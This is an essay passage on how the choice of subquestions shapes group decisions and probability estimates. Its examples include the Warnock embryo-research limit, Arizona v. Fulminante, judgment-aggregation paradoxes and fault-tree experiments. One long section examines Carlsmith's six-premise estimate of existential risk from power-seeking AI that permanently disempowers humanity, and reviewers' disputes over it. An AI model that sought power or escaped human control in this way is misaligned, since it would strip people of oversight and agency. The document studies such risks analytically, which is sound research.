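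The council largely kept the committee's question. It asked whether the limit is still proportionate and whether a longer one would be ethically justified, rather than when life begins. But it gave the subquestions different emphasis. In 1984 the committee placed the limit just before the embryo becomes an individual. The council chose 30 days partly so that scientists could study how the neural tube closes, which begins at about the point where some utilitarians in 1984 wanted research to stop. The new limit therefore needs a different justification from the old one. This doesn't mean a 30-day-old embryo can feel pain, since the nervous system probably begins to work much later.

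People disagree about the old justification. Blackshaw and Rodger (2021) criticised an article in favour of a longer limit for ignoring what they took to be the committee's argument, that an embryo becomes a distinct individual and a potential person only once the streak appears. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in a briefing for its review, said the committee never meant that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. On that reading the limit was a compromise, which is easier to revise than a claim about when a human individual begins. Both readings have some basis in what the committee and its chairman wrote. The three members who wanted a complete ban had a simpler explanation for demands to extend the limit. In 1984 they predicted that once the law allowed any research, people would press for more, and they said some already were.

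### Bentham and Thomson

Jeremy Bentham made a similar change of question in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), where he asked why the law ignored the interests of animals. If protection depended on the ability to reason or talk, a grown horse or dog would have a better claim to it than a month-old baby. So Bentham replaced "Can they reason?" with "Can they suffer?" Only the second question gives people a reason to protect a dog, even if their beliefs about its mind stay the same. But it leaves other matters open. In the same footnote, Bentham defended killing animals for food because they do not dread death long in advance and a slaughterer usually kills them faster than nature would. Warnock found the same gap when she considered pain as a test for embryos, because a question about suffering has little bearing on painless killing.

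Most people arguing about abortion disagreed about whether the fetus is a person. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson assumed for the sake of argument that it is one from conception, and asked instead what a right to life entitles anyone to. In her best-known example, you wake up to find that music lovers have connected a famous violinist to your kidneys, and he will die unless you stay connected for nine months. The violinist is a person, but Thomson thought you would be allowed to disconnect yourself, because a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body. A reader persuaded by this could still believe that the fetus is a person without concluding that abortion must be wrong. Critics have replied that the example resembles pregnancy after rape more closely than most pregnancies, because the music lovers kidnapped you, and that many abortions kill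 the fetus rather than just withdraw support. Thomson's question would not have helped the Warnock Committee, because an embryo in a dish is not using anyone's body.

### Describing a situation before judging it

In each of these cases somebody had to describe the situation before a moral principle could apply to it. A rule against killing persons can't settle how to treat an embryo until someone decides whether to describe the embryo as a person. The philosopher Barbara Herman made this argument about Kant's ethics in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985). Kant's test is whether you could want everyone to act on the principle behind your action, but you can't use it until you have described the action. A shopkeeper who thinks he is clearing old stock may see nothing to test. If he realises he is selling spoiled food to customers who trust him, he has a principle that will fail the test.

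Herman concluded that people need "rules of moral salience", which they learn mostly in childhood and use to pick out the features of a situation that call for moral attention. The rules don't determine what to do. A child who has learned that hurting someone always needs a justification will notice that an injection hurts, but may still decide that the nurse is right to give it.

John McDowell went further in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that nobody could write down everything a good person understands, because however carefully someone wrote the rules, a case would eventually arise in which applying them mechanically would seem wrong. He used Wittgenstein's example of a teacher who trains a pupil to keep adding 2. After 1,000 the pupil writes 1,004 and 1,008, and believes he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misunderstand the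 explanation too. Most people continue the series correctly because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and no further rule gives them that sense. McDowell thought moral understanding was similar. A kind person sees, without deducing it from a code, that a friend's distress is what matters in a situation.

If McDowell is right, nobody can give a decomposer a complete checklist of moral questions to ask. This supports the premise that choosing subquestions well takes general understanding. It does not rule out a machine having that understanding, because a system could learn from examples, as children do, instead of from rules. Researchers have begun to test language models for moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation.

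A defender of principles can reply that principles also guide description. In evidence to the Warnock Committee, some opponents of research began with the principle that scientists must not experiment on people without their informed consent, and this led them to point out that an embryo cannot consent. Similarly, the dissenters' principle about potential directed their attention to the person an embryo could become, while Warnock emphasised that an embryo of two, four or sixteen cells had only a remote connection with any future baby. Herman can accept much of this, since she thought the rules of salience themselves express respect for persons.

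The reply is correct as far as it goes, so description does not always come first. But a principle can direct someone's attention only if they recognise that it might apply. Kant saw that if applying every rule required another rule, no one could ever begin. At some point a person has to judge, without a further rule, that a case falls under a principle.

Given a list of familiar principles that included consent, pain, benefit and the right to life, a clerk could still probably have written down most of the arguments for and against embryo research that the committee considered. But the clerk would probably not have asked when an embryo can no longer become twins. To ask that, someone had to know embryology, and someone had to see that a fact about twins might matter morally. The committee had both kinds of knowledge. Its embryologist was Anne McLaren, and Times Higher Education's *Morality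 of shopping for babies at the clinical casbah*, a review of a later book by Warnock, remarks on how constantly Warnock refers to her.

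## How voting on subquestions changed the result in Arizona v. Fulminante

Appeal court judges often explain in writing what they think about each part of a case, so readers can work out what the court would have decided if it had counted the same opinions differently. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the method of counting determined whether a man convicted of murder got a new trial.

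In September 1982 someone shot Oreste Fulminante's eleven-year-old stepdaughter and left her body in the Arizona desert. Police suspected Fulminante, but he left the state without facing charges and later went to a federal prison in New York for a firearms offence. Another prisoner, Anthony Sarivola, was secretly a paid FBI informant. He told Fulminante he knew that other prisoners were treating him roughly because of a rumour that Fulminante had killed a child, and offered to protect him in return for the truth. Fulminante confessed. Sarivola's future wife, Donna, later said that Fulminante had also confessed to her after his release from prison. An Arizona jury heard about both confessions and convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death. Arizona's supreme court ordered a new trial without the confession to Sarivola, and the state asked the US Supreme Court to overturn that order.

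### Three issues and nine justices

The justices first had to decide whether Sarivola had coerced the confession. If he had, they had to decide whether admitting a coerced confession could ever be a harmless error, meaning that a conviction can stand if the judges are sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to it. If it could, they had to decide whether the error was harmless in this trial.

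| Justice | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | Outcome that follows from the justice's own views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | New trial |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | Conviction stands |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
| Souter | No | Yes | No position | Conviction stands |
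| **Majority** | **Yes, 5–4** | **Yes, 5–4** | **No, 5–3** | **Conviction stands, 5–4** |

Fulminante got a new trial because the Court counted the justices' votes issue by issue. A majority thought his confession was coerced, and a majority thought admitting it was not a harmless error. If each justice had voted only on the outcome, the conviction would have stood.

The three issues differed in kind. On coercion, Justice White admitted that the question was close but thought a credible threat of violence was enough. Chief Justice Rehnquist pointed out that Fulminante had formally agreed before trial that he had never shown fear of other prisoners or asked for protection. Whether admitting a coerced confession could ever be harmless was partly a moral question. Rehnquist thought judges could weigh a coerced confession against the other evidence, as they do with most mistakes at trial, whereas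 a biased judge affects the whole trial. White replied that the state should not prove its case by forcing a confession out of the accused, even a true one. The third issue, whether the error was harmless in this case, was largely a guess about the jury. Rehnquist relied on the second confession, but White doubted that the jurors would have believed Donna Sarivola's account of it without the first.

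Justice Kennedy's vote decided the case. He thought the confession was voluntary, so in his view there was no error and no reason for a new trial. But five of his colleagues had found that it was coerced. He accepted their finding for the purpose of his vote, to give the Arizona court a clear mandate in a capital case. He then voted for a new trial because he did not think the error was harmless.

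Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser (2021), in *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts*, interpret this as a strategic vote that let Kennedy influence the Court's rule on harmless error. That explanation doesn't fit the case very well, because Rehnquist wrote the Court's opinion on that rule and four of the five justices who supported it opposed the new trial. A justice could evidently help make the rule without being in the majority for a new trial. Whatever Kennedy's motive, he did not change his mind about the confession.

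Fulminante is a cleaner test than the air base study or the Warnock Committee because the justices' beliefs are on record and stay the same while the result changes. However, it compares splitting the question with not splitting it, rather than one list of subquestions with another. Some changes to the list would still have given Fulminante his new trial. For example, if the Court had merged the second and third issues and asked whether a coerced confession required a new trial in this case, at least five justices would have said yes.

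### The general form

With the issues merged in this way, Fulminante wins only if Sarivola coerced the confession (p) and using a coerced confession here required a new trial (q). Five justices accepted p and five accepted q, but only four accepted both, because Scalia accepted only p and Kennedy accepted only q. The Court had divided in the same pattern two years earlier in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.*, over whether a company could sue a state under a federal environmental law.

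Kornhauser and Sager (1993) called this the doctrinal paradox in *The One and the Many*. It can occur with as few as three voters. In a standard example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract (p) | Defendant broke it (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
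| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on p and q, and the court derives its conclusion from the results, so the defendant is liable. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on liability, and the defendant is not liable. Each judge is consistent, but a court that adopted all three majority votes as its own opinion would contradict itself.

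In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers List and Pettit noticed that the same thing can happen in any group whose members answer connected questions, and called the general problem the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the purchase. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so a vote on the premises would have them buy the guard. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions of the paradox to 1922 and 1952.

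### Why a better voting rule does not solve the problem

It is natural to suspect majority voting, and to hope that a two-thirds rule or something cleverer would do better. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions when a group of two or more people has to judge p, q, "p and q", and the denials of each:

- The rule works whatever the members believe, as long as each has an opinion on every proposition, does not contradict themselves, and accepts whatever follows from their other opinions.
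- It counts every member equally.
- It treats every proposition alike, so the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for all of them.
- The group's own judgments are as complete and consistent as those of its members, and include whatever follows from them.

The contract example contains most of the proof. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that these are not both true. If a rule treats all people alike and all propositions alike, its result can depend only on the number of supporters, so the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. If the group accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has rejected "not both" and must accept "both", which implies the valid contract it has just rejected.

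The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges if we add them in pairs, with one judge in each pair accepting both p and q and the other accepting neither. The three statements still have equal support. In a group with an even number of members, half may accept "both" and half "not both", and the rule then either gives contradictory results or leaves the matter open.

A group can avoid the impossibility result by giving up one of its conditions, such as by letting one member decide or leaving a question open unless nearly everyone agrees. The premise-based procedure gives up the equal treatment of propositions, because members vote on some and deduce the rest. List and Pettit thought this was often a good solution where people agree on which propositions come first, but they noted that nothing independently marks a proposition as a premise. Courts can usually take their premises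 from legal doctrine, but most other groups have to choose their own.

### Choosing the basic propositions

In 1991 the German parliament debated whether parliament and government should move from Bonn to Berlin. In *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) adapted the debate into an example with a committee of three. One member wants both institutions to move, another wants only parliament to move, and the third wants only the government to move. Each institution must be in one city or the other.

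The committee can settle the matter with two yes-or-no questions. It could ask about each institution separately, or ask about either one and then whether the two should be in the same city. The answers to any one of these three pairs of questions determine the answers to the others, so all three express the same choice. But the members' views lead to a different decision with each pair.

| Questions put to the vote | Majority answers | Decision |
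|---|---|---|
| Should parliament move? Should the government move? | Yes; yes | Both move |
| Should parliament move? Should they share a city? | Yes; no | Only parliament moves |
| Should the government move? Should they share a city? | Yes; no | Only the government moves |

Each member would get the result they want from one of these pairs. A member who could choose the questions and knew how the others would vote could get that result without persuading anyone or lying. This is stronger evidence than Fulminante that the choice of subquestions can determine the answer, because the group votes on subquestions in every row and only their wording changes.

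Cariani and colleagues then asked which procedures would give the same decision for every equivalent set of questions. If the group must reach a complete view and has enough basic propositions to consider (four are enough for a group of nine), it can get this consistency only by adopting one member's entire view and choosing that member solely by who agrees with whom. It could, for instance, adopt the view that the most members share and break ties using a fixed order of members, but that order would keep it from counting everyone equally. Unless the procedure always follows the same person, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their opinion.

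A group can avoid these difficulties by allowing itself to remain undecided. The Bonn committee, whose members all want different things, might then make no decision at all.

Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, studied how to protect a group from whoever sets its agenda. Two conditions turned out to be central. The group should decide each proposition only by its members' opinions about that proposition, and it should respect any consensus among them, even an implicit one. The workers' premise-based vote breaks both conditions because it overrides their unanimous opposition to buying the guard. But the contradictions come from taking a separate majority vote on every proposition, so a group that adopts these protections must give up something else.

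### Deciding by premises or by conclusion

The case for deciding by premises is that a group should be able to give reasons for what it does. If the conviction had stood, Fulminante could have objected that most of the Court thought the state had coerced his confession, and that most of the justices who considered whether admitting it was harmless thought it was not. A group also has to take its past decisions into account. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, the first two votes limit what it can consistently decide.

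However, a premise-based vote can override what most members concluded, even if they considered the whole question carefully. In Fulminante, it combined a premise that Scalia accepted with one that Kennedy accepted, and produced a result that neither thought correct on his own view of the case. The conclusion-based procedure counts each member's final judgment and gives the same answer to "Should both institutions move?" however the Bonn committee divides the problem. But, as *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) explains, it leaves the premises undecided, so the group has an answer without agreed reasons for it.

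Neither procedure consistently favours defendants. *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* (Rich and Knowlton, 2025) discusses an earlier example by Kornhauser and Sager in which a prisoner appeals on two grounds, either of which would be enough to win. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third accepts neither. The prisoner wins if the judges vote on the outcome but loses if they vote on each ground.

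In their 1993 article, Kornhauser and Sager argued that neither method is always better. They wanted judges to discuss the problem openly and hold a "metavote" on which method to use, considering factors such as whether the reasons matter more than the outcome and how serious the consequences are. This would be better than leaving the method unexamined, but judges could easily vote for whichever method gave the result they preferred. If every justice in Fulminante had done that, outcome voting would have won 5–4.

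Kornhauser and Sager later suggested, in work summarised by Rich and Knowlton, that outcomes matter more when a group is combining preferences and premises matter more when it is trying to find the truth. This is sensible advice, but many questions involve both. It is a question of fact whether Sarivola's offer frightened Fulminante into confessing, but someone's view on whether the law should ever excuse the use of a coerced confession depends partly on how much they value punishing the guilty compared with restraining the police.

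Rich and Knowlton think courts have less need than other groups to choose between voting on the outcome and voting on the issues. The vote on the outcome settles the dispute between the parties, and the majorities on particular issues can guide later cases even if some judges in those majorities were on the losing side. This fits Fulminante, where the defendant got a new trial but the state won the general rule that such errors can be harmless. Using both votes makes the contradiction less troublesome for future litigants, but the Court could not have used them to decide whether Fulminante himself should get a new trial.

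### When the effect disappears

If all the members of a group agree on every premise, they all draw the same conclusion, and it doesn't matter which procedure they use. Agreement on the conclusion alone is not enough, as the workers' case shows. But the members don't have to agree on every premise. In the contract example, both procedures would give the same result if the same two judges accepted both premises. List and Pettit also describe a weaker condition under which majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of voters: the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The justices in Fulminante could not have formed such a line, because Scalia and Kennedy would each have needed the place next to White's group of four.

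The effect also occurs only when a decomposer combines answers from several people who disagree, though it can occur even if each of them reasons well. A single person with consistent beliefs would give the same final answer for all three pairs of questions about Bonn and Berlin.

The case shows that the choice of subquestions can decide the result, but not that the choice is difficult. The three issues came from established law, and a competent clerk could have listed them. Even choosing questions to get a particular result may require little general understanding. For the Bonn committee, a short program given only the three members' views could try each pair of questions and find which pair produces the result a chosen member wants.

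## How a list of six premises shaped an estimate of AI risk

People's probability estimates are often inconsistent, so even one person's answer can depend on which subquestions they use. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity would permanently lose power to AI systems it could not control. He broke the question into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them together. The result was about 5 per cent, and his critics soon asked how much the choice of premises had affected it.

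### The six premises

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make plans to achieve objectives. They also understand what they could gain from power over people. This gives them a reason to seek it, because power helps with almost any objective. These are the "advanced systems" in the table.

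| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
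| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The 40 per cent for premise 5, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In symbols:

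P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

This formula is always correct. A perfectly consistent person could merge two premises or split one in two and get the same product. The list can therefore affect the estimate only through how people come up with the numbers or by leaving something out.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. His best guess varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Many changes to the premises could produce that figure, including simply doubling premise 5 to 80 per cent. Setting premise 1 to 100 per cent, which is easier to defend now than it was in 2021, would raise the total to only 8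 per cent.

### What reviewers did with the same list

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their probabilities. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both forecast AI progress, the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, about the same premises. The table gives their percentages for each premise, the product of those percentages, and the overall estimate they reported.

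| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11% | 12% |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters (medians, 2023) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2% | 1% |
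| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall estimate is more than a million times the lowest, although everyone used the same list. Most of that difference reflects beliefs about AI. Thorstad doubted that advanced systems would tend to seek power and that humanity could lose power permanently. Kokotajlo expected society to respond badly and thought a trillion-dollar failure would almost certainly lead to the loss of human control. This is strong evidence that a list of subquestions doesn't settle the answer by itself.

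In two rows, though, the product differs greatly from the overall estimate. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. Part of the gap may come from disasters that do not fit the premises, but he also worried that multiplying many steps makes the answer too low.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians for the six premises. This can happen even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, another 20 and 80, and the third 20 and 20. The median for each premise is 20 per cent, and the two medians multiply to 4 per cent. But if each person multiplies their own two numbers, the results are 16, 16 and 4 per cent, with a median of 16. The same kind of gap, between combining judgments on each premise and combining overall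 conclusions, decided Fulminante's case.

The superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance that advanced systems would be possible by 2070, but only a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by then. The definitions differ, though Carlsmith left open whether they differ enough to justify the gap.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

The best-known warning about estimates of this kind is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the result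 would have been 26 per cent.

Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* called the choice of six stages, rather than four or seven, purely arbitrary. With the same information about Trump, four stages at 50 per cent each would have given him a 6 per cent chance, and seven would have given him 0.8 per cent. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) pointed out that every other candidate had to pass similar tests. If each of the 17 candidates had a chance of about 1.6 per cent, their chances would add up to only 27 per cent, although one of them was almost certain to win.

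By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at about 75 per cent. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, called the mistake behind Silver's estimate the multiple-stage fallacy and divided it into three errors.

The first error is a failure to update. A forecaster who estimates the fifth stage should imagine a world in which Trump has already got through the first four, and in that world he is probably a much stronger candidate than he seemed in 2015. People find it hard to revise their beliefs far enough for an event they are only imagining. The second error is to treat a stage as necessary when there are other routes to the same outcome. The third is a preference for middling probabilities. A forecaster who is reluctant to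 say 95 per cent can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages.

Trump's victory does not prove that 2 per cent was too low, since unlikely things happen. The same Arbital article says that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, and that the more likely mistake was giving each late stage a 50 per cent chance if Trump had already passed the early ones. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses Silver's later view that he should have started from 10 to 12 per cent. Six stages at 70 per cent each would have given 12 per cent, so a fairly small error at every stage could explain the difference between the two estimates.

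### Conditions for disaster and conditions for survival

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, applied this criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He argued that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of six steps will end up near 1 in 64, or 1.6 per cent, whatever the subject. With three steps, they will end up near 1 in 8, or 12.5 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between the two.

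Carlsmith had anticipated part of this and added a version with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Their product is again about 5 per cent, but he deliberately made his numbers consistent, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the length of the list made no difference.

Soares's own numbers are a better test. With three premises he gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. With all six he gave 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent. His beliefs presumably stayed the same, since he gave both estimates in the same set of comments, and he attributed the lower figure to the fallacy he was describing. But he chose the numbers quickly and in steps of 5 per cent, and rounding alone could explain the eight-point gap. Even with six premises, his estimate was far above Carlsmith's, so most of their disagreement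 was about AI rather than the number of premises.

Soares objected more strongly to Carlsmith's choice to list six things that must go wrong for disaster to occur, rather than things that must go right for humanity to survive. In Soares's example of the second kind of list, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach safety seriously and competently. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival and therefore a 77.5 per cent chance of disaster. Soares said that these were not his real numbers.

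The next table shows what happens when somebody gives every condition the same probability out of habit.

| List | Chance of disaster if every condition gets 50% | Chance of disaster if every condition gets 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Six conditions for disaster | 1.6% | 26% |
| Three conditions for disaster | 12.5% | 51% |
| Three conditions for survival | 87.5% | 49% |
| Six conditions for survival | 98% | 74% |

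The table exaggerates the danger, because nobody should give every condition the same number regardless of what it is. But if people have even a mild tendency to do this, whoever writes the list can change their answer a lot without saying anything false.

Even almost certain conditions lower the estimate noticeably when there are many of them. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* imagined adding conditions such as the universe not having suddenly decayed into a different physical state. If a forecaster is too modest to give any of them more than 99 per cent, ten of them reduce the estimate by about a tenth.

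Carlsmith had also reversed his premises, which gave a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Soares pointed out that this does not answer his objection. Each reversed premise describes a way to escape disaster, and any one of them is enough, so cautious numbers still produce a high chance of survival. The rewording can still change how the estimate feels. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* restated the 5 per cent as 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, and thought that was an awful lot.

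### Carlsmith's replies

In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith argued that some claims do need many things to be true. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it makes sense to split the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. Refusing to split a claim can hide how much it requires. In his view, the intuitive case for worry contains at least three separate claims: advanced AI will arrive by 2070, making it safe is a real problem, and people will fail to solve it.

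He also thought humanity might survive without meeting every condition on Soares's list. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with mediocre researchers if the technical problem turned out to be easy. Suppose humanity is certain to survive if it meets all three conditions and has a 30 per cent chance otherwise. The chance of survival then rises from 22.5 to about 46 per cent.

Carlsmith admitted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, for instance if people built dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He would have added one or two percentage points to his estimate for such cases. Soares thought that this kind of reasoning made the total much too low. On premise 5, Carlsmith conceded that the kind of world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may also be the kind in which it takes over, so he was considering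 a higher number.

In one reply, Carlsmith suggested that if one underlying fact makes several stages more likely, the forecaster should make that fact a premise. For Trump, the fact might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. A forecaster could estimate how likely that was, then estimate Trump's chance of the nomination both if it was true and if it was false. Carlsmith thought it took "discriminating taste" to divide an argument in a way that shows how many separate claims it depends on.

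This supports the premise that choosing subquestions well takes general understanding. Silver would have needed to know a lot about voters, television and the other candidates to see in 2015 that Trump's skill as a campaigner connected all six stages. Knowing each stage separately would not have been enough. A related skill is choosing questions by how informative their answers would be. Carlsmith and Soares both knew the subject well but still disagreed about whether disaster or survival required many things to happen.

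Checking whether the framing of a question has shaped an estimate takes less understanding than correcting for it. Anyone can ask a forecaster to estimate the risk directly, then from a list of conditions for disaster, then from a list of conditions for survival, and see whether the three estimates agree. If they don't, someone still has to decide which one to trust.

### Choosing the outcome

Lifland objected to the outcome being estimated as well as the premises. He compared the problem to a board game, in which a good player looks for positions that make winning likely. He wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody would build a system that takes over. He thought Carlsmith's question led people to imagine one dangerous system and forget how many groups might build one. Carlsmith agreed that such a state mattered but worried that asking about good outcomes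 in general would bring in other risks, including people misusing AI that worked as intended, which he had excluded from his total.

Neither of them made a factual error. A government deciding how to regulate AI may care about misuse as much as loss of control, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate would cover only part of that risk.

Premise 6 depends more directly on values. Carlsmith gave it 95 per cent, Aschenbrenner gave it 50 per cent, and the superforecasters' median was 40 per cent. Aschenbrenner thought the values of AI systems that took power might be better than human values. Carlsmith regarded the premise as largely a matter of ethics, which made him less willing to defer to people chosen for their skill at forecasting. If he had adopted the superforecasters' 40 per cent and kept his other five numbers, his total would have fallen from about 5 to about 2 per cent. People with different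 values could therefore get different totals from the same list even if they agreed about everything AI would do. The list makes this judgment visible, whereas a single estimate of "catastrophe" would have hidden it.

### A car that will not start

Psychologists had studied how lists affect probability judgments long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Engineers use fault trees to organise the ways a machine can fail. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, and a final branch for "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

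People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had attributed 39 per cent of failures to those three, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. A third group saw a tree without the branches for the battery, fuel and other engine problems, and attributed 22.7 per cent of failures to "all other problems" when the figure should have been 61.1 per cent.

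Experienced mechanics also did this, though less severely. When three branches were missing, they raised their estimate for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. The mechanics must have known that ignitions fail, but they didn't fully use that knowledge when the tree left ignitions out. The woman with the bad knee could have overlooked her garden in the same way.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt Carlsmith's small allowance for routes outside his premises, since people tend to underestimate what a list leaves out. But his list may have had much smaller gaps than the psychologists' list, because they deliberately removed some of the most common causes, while he looked for missing routes and had critics who were keen to find more.

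The researchers also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects, so removing a branch is more dangerous than describing it briefly.

### Why the categories matter

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the underestimate. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which causes belong under "all other problems", or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

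In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another cause. They suggested that people start by dividing probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little for what they know. Each category starts at 14 per cent if there are seven, and at 25 per cent if there are four. Fox and Clemen called the result partition dependence, because the judged probabilities depend on how someone has divided the possibilities. In five studies they found it both for separate events and for numerical quantities. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. None of the older explanations could account for all of it.

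A premise that is either true or false has two categories, so the starting point is 50 per cent. If people stay too close to it, their overall estimate will depend on the number of premises. Suppose someone's considered view is that each of six stages has a 90 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, so the outcome has a 53 per cent chance. But each probability they state is a third of the way from their considered view towards 50 per cent. Asked directly about the outcome, they will say 52 per cent. They will get 35 per cent if they judge the stages in three pairs, and 20 per cent if they judge all six separately.

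For an unlikely outcome, the same habit makes the direct answer less accurate than the one built from stages. If the outcome has a 1 per cent chance, the person will say 17 per cent when asked directly. If it is split into six equally likely stages, each has a chance of about 46 per cent, which is so close to 50 that the habit changes the person's answers little, and their product is about 1.2 per cent. We therefore can't tell from this habit which method is better for AI risk, because that depends on whether the true risk is high or low, which is what we are trying to estimate. Carlsmith's method may have made his answer much too low if Soares was right about AI, but could have kept him from seriously overestimating the risk if Thorstad was right.

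### Objectives that people forget

Lists of goals can be as incomplete as lists of causes. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney asked people to write down their objectives for decisions that mattered to them, such as an MBA student's choice of summer internship. The participants then marked the objectives on a longer list that were relevant to them. They had left out nearly half of the objectives they marked, and they rated the omitted ones almost as important as those they had thought of themselves. The researchers found much the same at a technology company making strategic decisions.

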